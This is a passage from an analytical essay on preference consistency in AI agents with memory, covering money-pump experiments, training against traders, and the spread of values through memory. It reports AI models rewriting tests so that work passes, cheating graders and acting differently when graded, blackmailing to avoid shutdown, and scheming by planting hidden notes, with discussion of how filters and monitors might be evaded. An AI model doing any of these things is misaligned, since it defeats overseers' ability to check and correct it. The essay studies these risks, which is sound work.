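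Goldstein compares this to resolute choice, in which someone sticks to what an earlier choice implies even when they now prefer something else. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they are resolute and have already chosen A over B and B over C, they will also choose A over C, even though they prefer C. Goldstein leaves open whether the first choices gave such an agent consistent preferences, or whether its preferences still conflict and the earlier ones block the later ones.

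He also argues that the agent of one context shouldn't expect the agent of the next to share its goals. The next agent runs on the same weights but doesn't have the earlier answers. Persistent memory can supply those answers, which suggests that it could extend the agent of a context across many sessions. How far depends on the memory. A full transcript makes the sessions something close to one long conversation, while a separate memory for each customer produces a separate agent for each.

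The model also has to treat its record as binding, but only in the right cases. Luna did not treat its forgotten handbook as binding, and the Claude models that rewrote correct software tests applied their record in the wrong cases.

If an agent of this kind ran for longer, its first choices would also have more influence, so whichever customer happened to write first could set the price for months.

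Whether this counts as agreement depends on whether we measure the model alone or together with its notes. An assistant that consults its notes and always prices the cable at $8 has consistent preferences when the model and notes are taken together, but the model alone still prices it at $12 in one context and $8 in the other. Someone could test where the agreement comes from by changing the "$8" in the notes to "$12" and asking again. If the price changes to match, the agreement comes from the note. If the model gives the same price in both contexts without any note, the model itself has changed and its preferences have been fully reconciled.

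The trader can't profit either way as long as the notes load. The difference still matters to the company, because resetting the assistant's memory would bring back both prices.

Wentworth describes history-dependent choices another way. Someone might prefer New York to Boston if they have just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if they have come from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" count as different situations. Similarly, an assistant that refuses a $12 cable because it sold one for $8 on Monday is consistent if its memory counts as part of the situation. This is a reasonable way to model the assistant, but Bales's objection applies here too. With enough such distinctions, nearly any behavior becomes consistent, so calling the model consistent reveals little about whether it still has two prices.

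### Comparing the responses

The company has at least seven ways to deal with its assistant's two prices. Only the first would change the preferences themselves.

| Response | What it means for the cables | Memory it needs | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the preferences | The model values a cable at $10 in both contexts | Both choices side by side once, then a lasting change | None for cables, perhaps some for other goods |
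| Follow precedent | The first price applies from then on | A record of the first trade in every later session | Both prices in the model |
| Post one price | The company sets $10 for buying and selling | The price itself, but no past trades | Both prices in the model, and goods without a posted price |
| Label each preference with its scope | $12 if a client is waiting, $8 otherwise | The labels and the facts they depend on | The whole $4 gap |
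| Refuse suspicious trades | No buying back what it recently sold for less | A log of goods, prices and traders | The whole gap, wherever the log shows no pattern |
| Give each context a veto | Buy below $8, sell above $12 | No past trades | Both prices, and missed trades in between |
| Accept small losses | Trade freely up to a monthly limit | Accounts that show the total loss | The whole gap |

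For a single good, posting a price seems the best of these. It requires almost no memory and works from the first trade. But the price can go out of date. If cables fall to $7 elsewhere, anyone can buy them there and sell them to the company for $10 until it notices. The company therefore also needs to limit how many it will buy.

Scope labels protect the company only if a trader can't fake the facts behind them. A trader can easily write an urgent message, but it is much harder to fake a record of a waiting client in the company's own order system. Labels are also more useful for identifying legitimate differences between contexts than for removing the others.

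A check for suspicious trades can run in ordinary software outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But a trader with two accounts might get past it, and it could also block an honest customer from returning a cable.

Accepting small losses can be sensible. Each round trip costs the company $3.98, so a check that takes $40 worth of an employee's time pays for itself only if it prevents at least eleven rounds. But a trader who has found the gap has no reason to stop before then. A loss limit of $20 a month would stop the assistant after five rounds.

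Revising the agent's preferences takes the most work of any option when only one type of cable is involved, and it could erase differences that the company wants to keep. Revision becomes more attractive as the agent's job grows. A company with three kinds of cable can set a price for each, but nobody can write a rule for every trade-off in advance if the agent handles 10,000 products and also negotiates deadlines, refunds and discounts. A model whose preferences already agree would then save far more work.

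## Does being exploited make people more consistent?

Being exploited makes people more consistent in the laboratory, when an experimenter trades directly against someone's inconsistency (a "money pump") and the person sees the loss within minutes. Ordinary buying and selling has a weaker and less reliable effect. People are a useful comparison for AI agents because they carry memories between settings, and economists have been running money pumps on them since at least 1990.

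### A safer bet and a long shot

Most of these experiments use an inconsistency that economists call preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, used this pair:

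- **The safer bet:** an 81% chance of £4, otherwise nothing
- **The long shot:** a 19% chance of £18, otherwise nothing

The safer bet pays £3.24 on average and the long shot £3.42. Of the 175 students in the experiment, 76 chose the safer bet when they had to pick one. But 49 of those 76 had earlier priced the two bets separately and asked for more money to give up the long shot than the safer bet. Of the 99 who chose the long shot, only 10 had put a higher price on the safer bet.

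Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward. Someone who starts from £18 has to make a large adjustment and tends to stop too early. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that this overpricing of long shots is the main cause, and that cyclic preferences can't adequately explain the pattern. So the conflict arises mostly because the same person values the same bet differently when choosing and when pricing, much as the purchasing assistant values the same cable differently in urgent and bargain sessions.

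Suppose a player chooses the safer bet, but would buy or sell the long shot at £5 and the safer bet at £3. A trader can then do the following:

1. Sell the player the long shot for £5.
2. Offer to swap it for the safer bet, which the player accepts.
3. Buy the safer bet back for £3.

The trader has both bets again, and the player is £2 poorer.

Real people are somewhat harder to exploit than this, because they usually ask more for a thing than they would pay for it. In the first round, the students wanted £5.39 on average to sell the long shot but offered only £3.93 to buy it. A trader therefore has to sell them the long shot for £3.93 and buy the safer bet from them at their average asking price of £3.49, which leaves a profit of 44 pence. These averages are only a rough guide, because they include students who preferred the long shot. The committee that bought cables below $8 and sold them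 above $12 had a similar gap between its buying and selling prices.

### Trading against the reversal

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran the money pump on participants. Whenever a participant's choices and prices conflicted, the rules forced them to make the losing trades. According to Loomes and colleagues, people who repeated the same task soon gave answers that nobody could exploit. That isn't very surprising, since anyone who loses money each time they name a high price will try a lower one. More interestingly, these people also avoided exposing themselves to losses on new pairs of bets.

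Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, asked whether exploiting people's inconsistency in one setting would also make them more consistent in another, where inconsistency cost nothing. It did, even when the second setting involved hypothetical bets on experiences in nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Participants' preference reversals stopped because they lowered the prices at which they would buy and sell the riskier bets, not because they changed which bet they preferred.

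This result comes closer to reconciliation than any other evidence so far. The participants could have removed the conflict by changing either their choices or their prices. They changed their prices, which Tversky and colleagues had identified as the main source of the error, and did so even for bets that nobody had traded against. The purchasing assistant would be doing the equivalent if a loss on cables led it to correct its prices for batteries and adapters too.

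The participants may instead have learned only to name lower prices for long shots. That rule would remove the usual reversal even if they never compared a price with a choice. Loomes and colleagues describe a 2007 follow-up in which Cherry and Shogren found that the money pump also tended to lower people's prices for improbable prizes outside the reversal tasks. People might do this because they understood the mistake or because they were following the simpler rule. An experiment in which people had to raise a price to become consistent would help distinguish these explanations.

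The follow-up also included a version in which Cherry and Shogren taught participants about money pumps with hypothetical examples and took no money from them. The effects still appeared, so at least in that experiment, explaining money pumps could replace actually exploiting people.

### Markets where nobody exploits the conflict

Few people meet a trader who exploits their inconsistent preferences so openly. Loomes and colleagues point out that people mostly encounter such schemes as confidence tricks, and they suspect that simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, protect people better than consistent preferences do. They argue that learning how ordinary markets affect preferences requires studying markets where nobody exploits an individual's preference reversals.

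They did this with repeated auctions. The students traded in 33 groups of five or seven. In a selling auction, each student owned a bet and stated the prices at which they would sell it. The median response set the market price, and students willing to accept that price sold. Buying auctions worked the same way in reverse. Each auction ran for six rounds, and after every round the students learned the price and whether they had traded. The students chose directly between the two bets only once, at the end.

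| Auction | Inconsistency | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 10 | 12 |

In total, 59 students were inconsistent in the first round of the selling auctions and 61 in the last, about a third of the sample. The students did become more consistent in another respect, as the average gap between what they asked for the long shot and what they would pay for it fell from £1.46 to £0.53. That gap had been protecting them from the trader, but the prices they would pay fell too, so the trader's rough margin barely changed, from 44 to 46 pence.

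The reason is probably that an auction gives students feedback on their asking prices, but not on whether those prices agree with their choices between bets. Suppose a student would accept £3 for a bet but asks for £5. If the market price is £4, the student keeps a bet worth £3 and misses the chance to sell it for £4, which is a reason to ask for less next time. If the market price is £2.50, the student would have kept the bet anyway, and if it is £6, the student sells for £6 anyway. In general, with an asking price *a*, a true value *v* and a market price *p*, a mistake costs the seller money only when *p* falls between *v* and *a*.

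*The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) had earlier reported more encouraging results. After five repetitions of an auction, people's bids mostly agreed with their choices, and the usual reversal was no longer more common than its opposite. But the second-lowest asking price set the market price in these auctions. Loomes and colleagues argue that such a low price can pull down what people ask for the long shot, because they are less sure what it is worth. The reversals would then fade without anyone correcting an error.

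### Discovering a preference or copying a price

The dispute is about what people are converging on. *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden sets out two possibilities. People may have settled underlying preferences that they gradually learn to act on, or their preferences may adjust to the prices they see, which the paper calls shaping.

In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) report the clearest test of shaping. They gave 204 students a lottery that paid £50 with a 5% chance and £1 otherwise, worth £3.45 on average. Before trading, each student predicted the price in another group by picking a range from a list. Half saw a list that ran down from "£20 or more", and the other half saw one that ran up from £1 to £2 to "£5.10 or more". Both lists covered every possible price, so neither gave any information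 about the lottery's value.

In the first round, the average market price was £10.19 in the groups with the high list and £6.90 in the groups with the low list. By the eighth round, the prices had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant. Chance had decided who saw which list, so eight rounds of trading should have brought the two prices together if people had been discovering settled preferences. The students made a second prediction from the same lists just before the last round, which may have widened the gap, but it was significant in the seventh round too.

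However, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little sign that people followed prices in their auctions. Participants mainly lowered their bids after a bad result. A moderate amount of market experience removed the usual reversal, but the opposite reversal began to appear as trading continued.

That last result is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that stops as soon as people look consistent. If someone lowers their price for the long shot after every disappointment, the price will at some point match their choices, and a researcher who measures then will see agreement. A few rounds later, the price may be too low. This objection applies less to the money pump experiments, because they penalize the inconsistency itself and not just a bad result, but it would be good to know how their participants priced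 bets a month later.

### Learning from the market or leaving it

Experienced traders might be more consistent because trading taught them something, or because inconsistent people avoid markets or quit trading. *The Market* (List and Millimet, 2004) tried to separate these explanations with 277 children and teenagers at a shopping mall. Some came for a sports card show, where people buy, sell and swap collectible cards, and the others were just visiting the mall.

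Each child chose a combination of juice boxes and bags of chips from each of 11 sheets. List and Millimet counted the choices that no stable ranking could explain. For example, a child might pick bundle A on a sheet that also offers B, then pick B on a sheet that also offers a bundle with more of both snacks than A. The young card traders averaged 1.74 such choices, compared with about 4.5 for the other visitors.

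To find out how much of this difference came from learning, the researchers gave about half of the other visitors roughly $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, which they could keep, sell or trade. The researchers assigned the gifts by the hour at which each child took part. Seven months later, 104 of the original children returned and made similar choices with gum and candy bars. Those who had traded their gifts averaged 1.93 fewer violations than before. The children who got no gift and stayed out of the market hardly changed.

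List and Millimet attribute about half of the original difference to market experience and half to the kind of child who takes up card trading. The test used snacks, so the experience also seems to have improved decisions about goods the children hadn't been trading. Nobody had set out to exploit their snack choices, so if the effect is real, ordinary trading can improve decisions more generally.

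The evidence for learning is weaker than that summary suggests. The children chose how much to trade, and the improvement was concentrated among those who became regular traders. Their violations fell by 3.58 on average, compared with 0.43 for children who only got rid of their gifts. It is safer to compare all returning children based only on whether they got the gift. At the second test, those with the gift averaged about 2.95 violations and those without it about 3.45. The difference is small, and List and Millimet's estimates that rely on the random gift are not statistically significant. Fewer than half of the children who could have received a gift came back, which adds to the uncertainty.

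A market can also produce orderly prices without making its traders more consistent. List and Millimet had groups of 12 children buy a worthless baseball card from 12 dealers, after telling each child privately what the card was worth to them in the experiment. Even when all the buyers had made many inconsistent snack choices, prices settled close to the $13 to $14 that standard theory predicts. Consistency was easier here because the children didn't have to work out their own preferences. But the result is a reason not to judge traders' consistency by market prices. A company could see sensible average prices across thousands of purchases while its assistant still valued the same cable at $8 one time and $12 another.

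### What an agent with notes would lack

The participants in the money pump experiments had three advantages over the purchasing assistant. They saw the loss right after the choices that caused it, they paid for it themselves, and they remembered it.

The feedback probably needed more than speed to be effective. Loomes and colleagues' students also got immediate feedback, after every round, but about as many were inconsistent at the end as at the start. In the money pump, the loss came from the conflict itself, so the person could connect the two. The assistant gets no such feedback from its cable trades unless a record lists them together and shows the total loss.

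The second advantage may matter less. The company bears the assistant's losses, but Cherry and Shogren's participants learned from examples in which nobody lost anything, and a developer can easily put a written explanation of a money pump into a model's context. The explanation might not change the model's prices for long, though. People who read about a hypothetical loss already care about their own money, and Claudius's plan to end its discounts lasted only days.

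Retention is the biggest difference. The children in the mall brought whatever they had learned to a new test seven months later, without anyone choosing which experiences to remind them of. An agent with fixed weights relies on its memory system to load the right note.

Agents, like people, can apply a lesson too broadly. After being money-pumped, people lowered their prices for improbable prizes in general. Liang and colleagues' agents similarly overgeneralized permission to skip confirmations. An assistant that wrote "I overpay when a request is urgent" might stop losing money to the trader but also refuse to pay $12 for a cable that a client needed that day.

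The drift toward observed prices could affect AI agents too. If an assistant's notes are full of past prices, it may treat them as evidence of what a cable is worth, even when they only reflect what earlier traders got it to accept. Nobody seems to have repeated the two-list experiment on AI agents.

The habit of ignoring unsolicited offers would be much easier to transfer. A company can write it into the assistant's instructions before the assistant has lost anything, though this would not change either price.

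## Would the pressure change the model itself, and toward which preferences?

The pressure could change the model itself, but only if someone uses the losses to train it. Memory notes don't change the weights, so a fresh copy of the model without those notes still has both prices. Experiments with probabilities show that training against a trader can bring a model's answers closer together across contexts. But any single price is consistent if the model uses it in every context, so whether the purchasing assistant ends up at $8, $12 or another price depends on what else the training rewards.

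### How a trading loss could reach the weights

| Route | Who notices the loss | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on long simulated tasks | The scoring program, if both trades fall within one run | Nobody, because the money is simulated |
| Training on records of real use | The company, if it checks its accounts | The company |
| Correcting a reported failure | Whoever spots the pattern and tells the developer | The company, and then the developer, who pays for the fix |

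Training on simulated tasks could put the most direct pressure on the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the choices behind high scores more likely. Suppose a developer has the assistant run a simulated stockroom for a month, with memory notes, and scores it on the cash and stock left at the end. If the simulation includes a trader who buys cables from the assistant at $8.01 and sells them back at $11.99, the gap between the assistant's prices lowers its score.

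If each session is scored as a separate task, none of the scores will include the loss. An urgent task would probably reward getting the cable on time, and a bargain task would reward clearing stock, so training could even push the two prices further apart.

The loss also has to be distinguishable from luck. Suppose the final balance typically differs from its average by about $100 for unrelated reasons. Detecting a $4 loss with reasonable confidence would then take roughly 5,000 runs with the loss and 5,000 without. If the trader completes ten rounds per run, the loss is $40, and about 50 runs of each kind are enough.

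Training also can't reinforce something the model never tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with problems in which a key usually opens a chest and the agent can switch to a hammer if the key fails. On new problems, reinforcement learning closed 74 to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible strategy. But when switching was rare, training kept rewarding the key and cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. If the purchasing assistant compares its past trades before buying in only one in 10,000 runs, there is an 82% chance that it never does so in 2,000 runs, in which case training can't reinforce it.

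In the same experiment, training improved the models' choices without making their implied beliefs more accurate, because the reward depended only on the choices. Something similar could happen with prices. An assistant that never buys back what it recently sold would keep the trader's $3.98 just as well as one that valued the cable at $10 everywhere, so both would get the same score.

### What varied training favors

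More varied training might favor a general solution over a rule about cables. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer can run 1,000 rounds of training. If every round involves cables, a trick that works only for cables gets 1,000 chances to be rewarded. If the developer splits the rounds evenly among ten kinds of task, including cables, the trick gets only 100 chances, while a strategy that works on every task still gets 1,000.

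These researchers are most interested in reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it wins and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

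A reward-seeking assistant would have the same aim in every context, but its prices could still differ. It could pay $12 for an item when it expects the grader to care about speed, and sell the same item for $8 when it expects the grader to care about clearing stock. Varied training could therefore make the model's aims agree without eliminating the trader's profit.

### Records, ratings and complaints

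Real records contain losses, but training on them doesn't necessarily correct the model's preferences. The simplest method is to train the model to predict the records. If a log contains an urgent purchase at $12 and a bargain sale at $8, a model that learned to predict it perfectly would keep both prices. Dragonevskiy's theorem about two disagreeing authors describes the same problem. For training to correct the prices, someone first has to label the pair of trades as a mistake.

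User ratings could make the problem worse, because the trader is also a user. Claudius's customers presumably enjoyed their discounts, so training on their ratings would have made Claudius even more generous. The people who paid for the discounts were not in the conversation and could not rate it.

The third route begins when a developer learns about a failure. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI often turns a known failure into a fixed set of test tasks that it tracks across model generations. It also counts signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning. The failures it tests for in GPT-6.2 include misleading users, exceeding permissions and carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents. Those tests probably wouldn't catch the assistant's two prices, since each cable trade is honest and within its permissions.

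A company that loses $40 may not complain. But many companies use the same weights, so a trader who finds the gap at one can try to exploit it at the others. If 10,000 companies lose $40 each, the total is $400,000, and the developer has a reason to look for the cause.

### Training a model against a trader

Two projects have trained models directly against exploitation, though both concern probabilities rather than prices.

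Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions correctly while keeping a trader's guaranteed profit low. For a statement and its negation, the profit per unit staked is

|P(statement) + P(negation) − 1| / 2

For one statement in two question formats, it is

|P(first format) − P(second format)| / 2

The training sharply reduced both profits, but two of the first four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every statement a probability of 50%. The probabilities of a statement and its negation then add up to 100%, and the answer is the same in every format. No trader can profit from such answers, but they are useless. In the other, the model gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

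He then added a calibration term to the training penalty. For statements whose truth he knew, it was

0.5 × (p − t)²

Here *p* is the model's probability, and *t* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The model now incurred a penalty for answering 50% to everything.

| Training | Average profit across formats | Median profit on negations | Facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
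| None | 0.097 | 0.237 | 55% |
| Facts only | 0.116 | 0.282 | 83% |
| Facts and trader penalty | 0.043 | 0.003 | 79% |
| Facts, trader penalty and calibration | 0.041 | 0.0015 | 85% |

The third row comes from the first experiment and the others from the second. Doubling the profit across formats gives the average gap between the two probabilities. This gap was about 19 percentage points in the untrained model and about 8 after the full training. That is a large improvement, but a trader could still profit from the remaining gap.

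Eight of the ten runs with the calibration term passed the stability test that Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. The term may not fully explain this, because those runs also used a weaker trader penalty and he kept the best version of the model from each run. In four further runs with the full-strength penalty, the model got 85% of the facts right, which suggests that the weaker penalty wasn't the main reason.

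Without the trader penalty, the calibration term did not improve agreement across formats, and the profit was 0.137, no better than after training on facts alone. In this experiment, making the model more accurate in each context was evidently not enough to make the contexts agree. Training on facts alone even made the model less consistent on a logical pattern that the training didn't cover, raising the average profit from about 0.004 to 0.020.

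The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family, where it halved the profit across formats. It was less stable on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where one of four runs collapsed to 51% on the facts. Two adjusted settings avoided this, but each had only two runs.

In another version, a small neural network had to find the profitable bets itself among decoys that could never guarantee a profit. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the profitable bets, up from about half. This version is closer to what a developer would need, since nobody can list every pair of contexts in which an agent might contradict itself.

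*Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, ICML 2026) introduces a related method called Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalizes a model when its answers allow a Dutch book, using four kinds of logical relation. Models trained this way gave more coherent probabilities than models trained to match known outcomes, including on questions unlike those in the training. The paper also reports that common ways of improving calibration left logical violations unchanged. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the things it calls 70% likely turn out to be true.) This agrees with Dragonevskiy's finding that accuracy and consistency need separate training.

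### What is missing for preferences

The calibration term works because a statement is true or false whatever the model thinks, but there is no such independent answer for what a cable is worth. Training against a cable trader could therefore collapse in much the same way, producing an assistant that values every product at $10. No trader could exploit a difference between contexts, but the company would pay $10 for a paper clip and sell a laptop for the same amount.

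A developer can supply a target, such as the company's profit or a list of approved prices. Buchanan and Foster successfully trained a model toward a chosen attitude to risk, which suggests that models can learn preferences this way. But they chose that target themselves, and a trader's profits don't indicate which preferences to train toward.

The developer also has to decide in which contexts the model's preferences should agree. A statement has the same truth value in Russian and English, but an urgent request can make a cable worth more. A penalty on every price difference would train the assistant to ignore a client's wait when pricing the cable. To avoid this, the training data would need some examples that hold the relevant facts constant, as the cable test does, and others in which the price should differ.

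### How far a correction would carry

A developer who fixes the cable prices might change nothing else. The best evidence comes from attempts to correct much more serious behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional situations where a model can reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

They trace the problem mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. The models had learned to behave well in conversation, but they didn't reliably do so in tasks where they used tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

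Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting temptations very similar to those in the test reduced the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also contained careful reasoning about ethics, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples. Kutasov and colleagues matched that last result with a very different set, one twenty-eighth the size, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader test of alignment.

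It also helped to train the model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories and documents didn't target blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

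By analogy, a thousand examples of pricing cables at $10 might teach the assistant only about cables. Examples that explain why a buyer's mood or wording shouldn't change what a product is worth might also affect how it handles batteries, refunds and deadlines. The analogy is loose, because most people agree that blackmail is wrong and the model had read a great deal about why, whereas the right price for a cable depends on one company's circumstances.

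Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, gives a less favorable assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best after many attempts, on older models and a limited set of tests.

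Training a model to behave badly can also affect its other behavior unpredictably. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025, Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them impossible to complete honestly. It learned to cheat when it faced a grader but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the prompt said it would be graded on the task and made the grader visible.

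Qi and colleagues' model learned to behave one way on graded tasks and kept another way of behaving for everything else. Training the purchasing assistant against a simulated trader could have the same result. The assistant might hold to one price when the situation looks like a test and return to $8 and $12 with real customers.

### Does an inconsistent agent have a reason to change?

The argument that losses force consistency depends on the agent counting them as losses, and it may not. Each trade looked like an improvement to the assistant at the time. If a cable is worth exactly $8 to the assistant and also exactly $12, then $8 and $12 are implicitly worth the same to it. Repeating this reasoning makes any two sums equivalent, so being $4 poorer is no reason for the assistant to become more consistent rather than less.

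This argument seems to prove too much. The assistant presumably prefers more money to less in every context, which conflicts with holding both prices. It could resolve the conflict by becoming indifferent to money, but one local inconsistency is easier to give up than a preference that affects everything else it does. The company also doesn't want to lose money, whatever the assistant prefers, and it can replace the assistant.

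So there is some reason to expect change toward consistency. The pressure comes from preferences that already agree, either the agent's or its owner's, so an agent with very few of those would be under less pressure to change.

### Choosing between $8 and $12

If training forces the two prices together and does nothing else, the mix of examples may decide the result. Suppose it changes each price as little as possible, with the cost of a change equal to its square. If *u* is the number of urgent examples and *b* the number of bargain examples, the common price is

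(12u + 8b) / (u + b)

With equal numbers of urgent and bargain examples, the assistant settles on $10. With three urgent examples for every bargain one, it settles on $11. Real training is much messier, but the example shows how the price could depend on which examples happened to be collected.

Rewarding the company's results would be better. If a wholesaler always has the cable for $9 and can deliver it in time, a spare is worth about $9 to the company in both kinds of session, so both of the old prices were wrong, as was their average.

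Forcing two answers to agree can also make them less accurate. In one comparison, Dragonevskiy adjusted a model's probabilities until they were consistent, without training it. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of phrasings. The fall is small enough to be chance, but a compromise between a good answer and a bad one does make the good one worse.

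Earlier training can also influence the direction. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read synthetic documents about their intended behavior before alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had read. If the same is true of prices, a model that had read about the importance of never keeping a client waiting might draw a different lesson from the cable losses than one that had read about thrift.

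### When an agent settles its own values

An agent with memory might also choose which preferences to move toward by reflecting on its past decisions. Herd's "value crystallization" could continue until the agent reaches reflective stability, where further reflection no longer changes its values. He says in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that this could be good or bad. The end point might depend heavily on what the agent happens to encounter first, or it might be predictable to someone who understood the starting model well enough.

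His examples also show how an agent's behavior can change while its stated values stay the same. An agent committed to being honest and helpful to people might conclude that some animals or AIs count as people, save that conclusion, and extend the old commitment to them. Similarly, the purchasing assistant might keep its goal of serving the company but decide that suppliers are part of the company's community, so it could then pay them $12 in every session.

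In the hopeful case, reflection favors a model's better values. If a model behaves well in most contexts and badly in a few, then when it sees both, it may recognize the bad behavior as an exception and reject it. Training the model on selected notes from this reflection could then make the correction last.

Kutasov and colleagues' work offers some support. To produce their advice examples, they had Claude Sonnet 4 write a response and then rewrite it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Training on the rewritten responses made the same model behave better. Its rate of bad behavior was about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. A model's own revisions can evidently improve it, but people had chosen the constitution as the standard, and a model that has to pick its own might do worse.

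The hopeful case also assumes that the better value is the more common one, or at least the one the model follows when the two conflict. Opus 4.7 followed the worse habit when it reported a security bug and then rewrote the test to accept the bug.

### When a rare preference records itself

A shared memory may favor some preferences for a reason unrelated to how common or sensible they are. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in May 2025 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that some preferences give an agent a reason to write them down. An agent that wants to influence the distant future has a motive to make later sessions share that aim, while an agent that only wants a cable by noon does not.

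The post describes a hypothetical AI that, in some contexts, dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually its response is trivial. Occasionally, it leaves a striking note in a memory that humans can't read, and later sessions become more likely to share the concern. Eventually the concern might be strong enough for the AI to secretly tamper with the data used to train future models. Redwood Research grants that the original motive might be justifiable.

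Whether such a preference spreads depends on how many new sessions each affected session converts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the affected sessions write a note and each note converts three more sessions. Each affected session then converts an average of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 new ones. If the preference starts in a single session, the tenth round of spreading would convert about 58. If a filter removes half of the notes, the average falls to 0.75 and the preference dies out. A filter can therefore miss many notes and still stop the spread, unless the agent learns to write notes that get past it.

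This would make the agent more consistent across contexts, which is why Redwood Research considers it dangerous. An AI that schemes (hides its aims from its developer) in only a few contexts could come to scheme in all of them. Tests before release might miss this, because the memory that causes it would build up over a whole deployment.

The post called the risk speculative because there were no clear examples at the time. Experiments by Mao and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues have since demonstrated parts of the process. But the agents in those experiments saved ideas that came from users, so neither group tested whether a preference spreads further when the agent itself wants later sessions to share it.

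One could test this by giving a few sessions in a long deployment one of two preferences. One would concern only the current task, while the other would include a wish that future sessions share it. If the second spread further through the same memory, that wish would account for the extra spread. Redwood Research expects difficulty building a model that has such a preference only occasionally and in a natural way. An instruction that creates the preference might also amount to an instruction to write a note for future sessions.

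### Limiting what memory can spread

Redwood Research suggests several ways to limit the spread. A developer can divide the memory into independent banks, run some copies without memory, or periodically delete the memory's contents. If the developer trains the model during deployment, it can also restore an earlier version of the weights. In the example above, deleting the memory after every five rounds would limit the preference to about eight new sessions per round instead of 58.

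These measures also prevent useful reconciliation. Separate memory banks keep the records of the $8 and $12 trades apart, and a reset deletes the note in which the assistant worked out what a cable is worth. A developer could save such notes before a reset, but someone would have to decide which ones to keep.

An option with fewer drawbacks is to have a second copy of the model, without the memory, monitor the first. The monitor can't pick up a preference from notes it never reads, but it might miss context it needs to recognize a bad action, and it shares any faults in the weights. For the purchasing assistant, the developer could give both copies the same request. If the copy with memory offers $12 and the other offers $8, the difference shows how much the notes affect the offer.

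Redwood Research also proposes repeating safety tests during deployment and asking the AI to look for suspicious patterns in its memory. Redwood thinks these two measures and the monitor could remove much of the risk with little loss of capability. But the AI might not report a preference it has come to share, so the memory check is most reliable early on. Keeping the memory in plain text would let people inspect it too, although an agent could hide a message in ordinary-looking notes.
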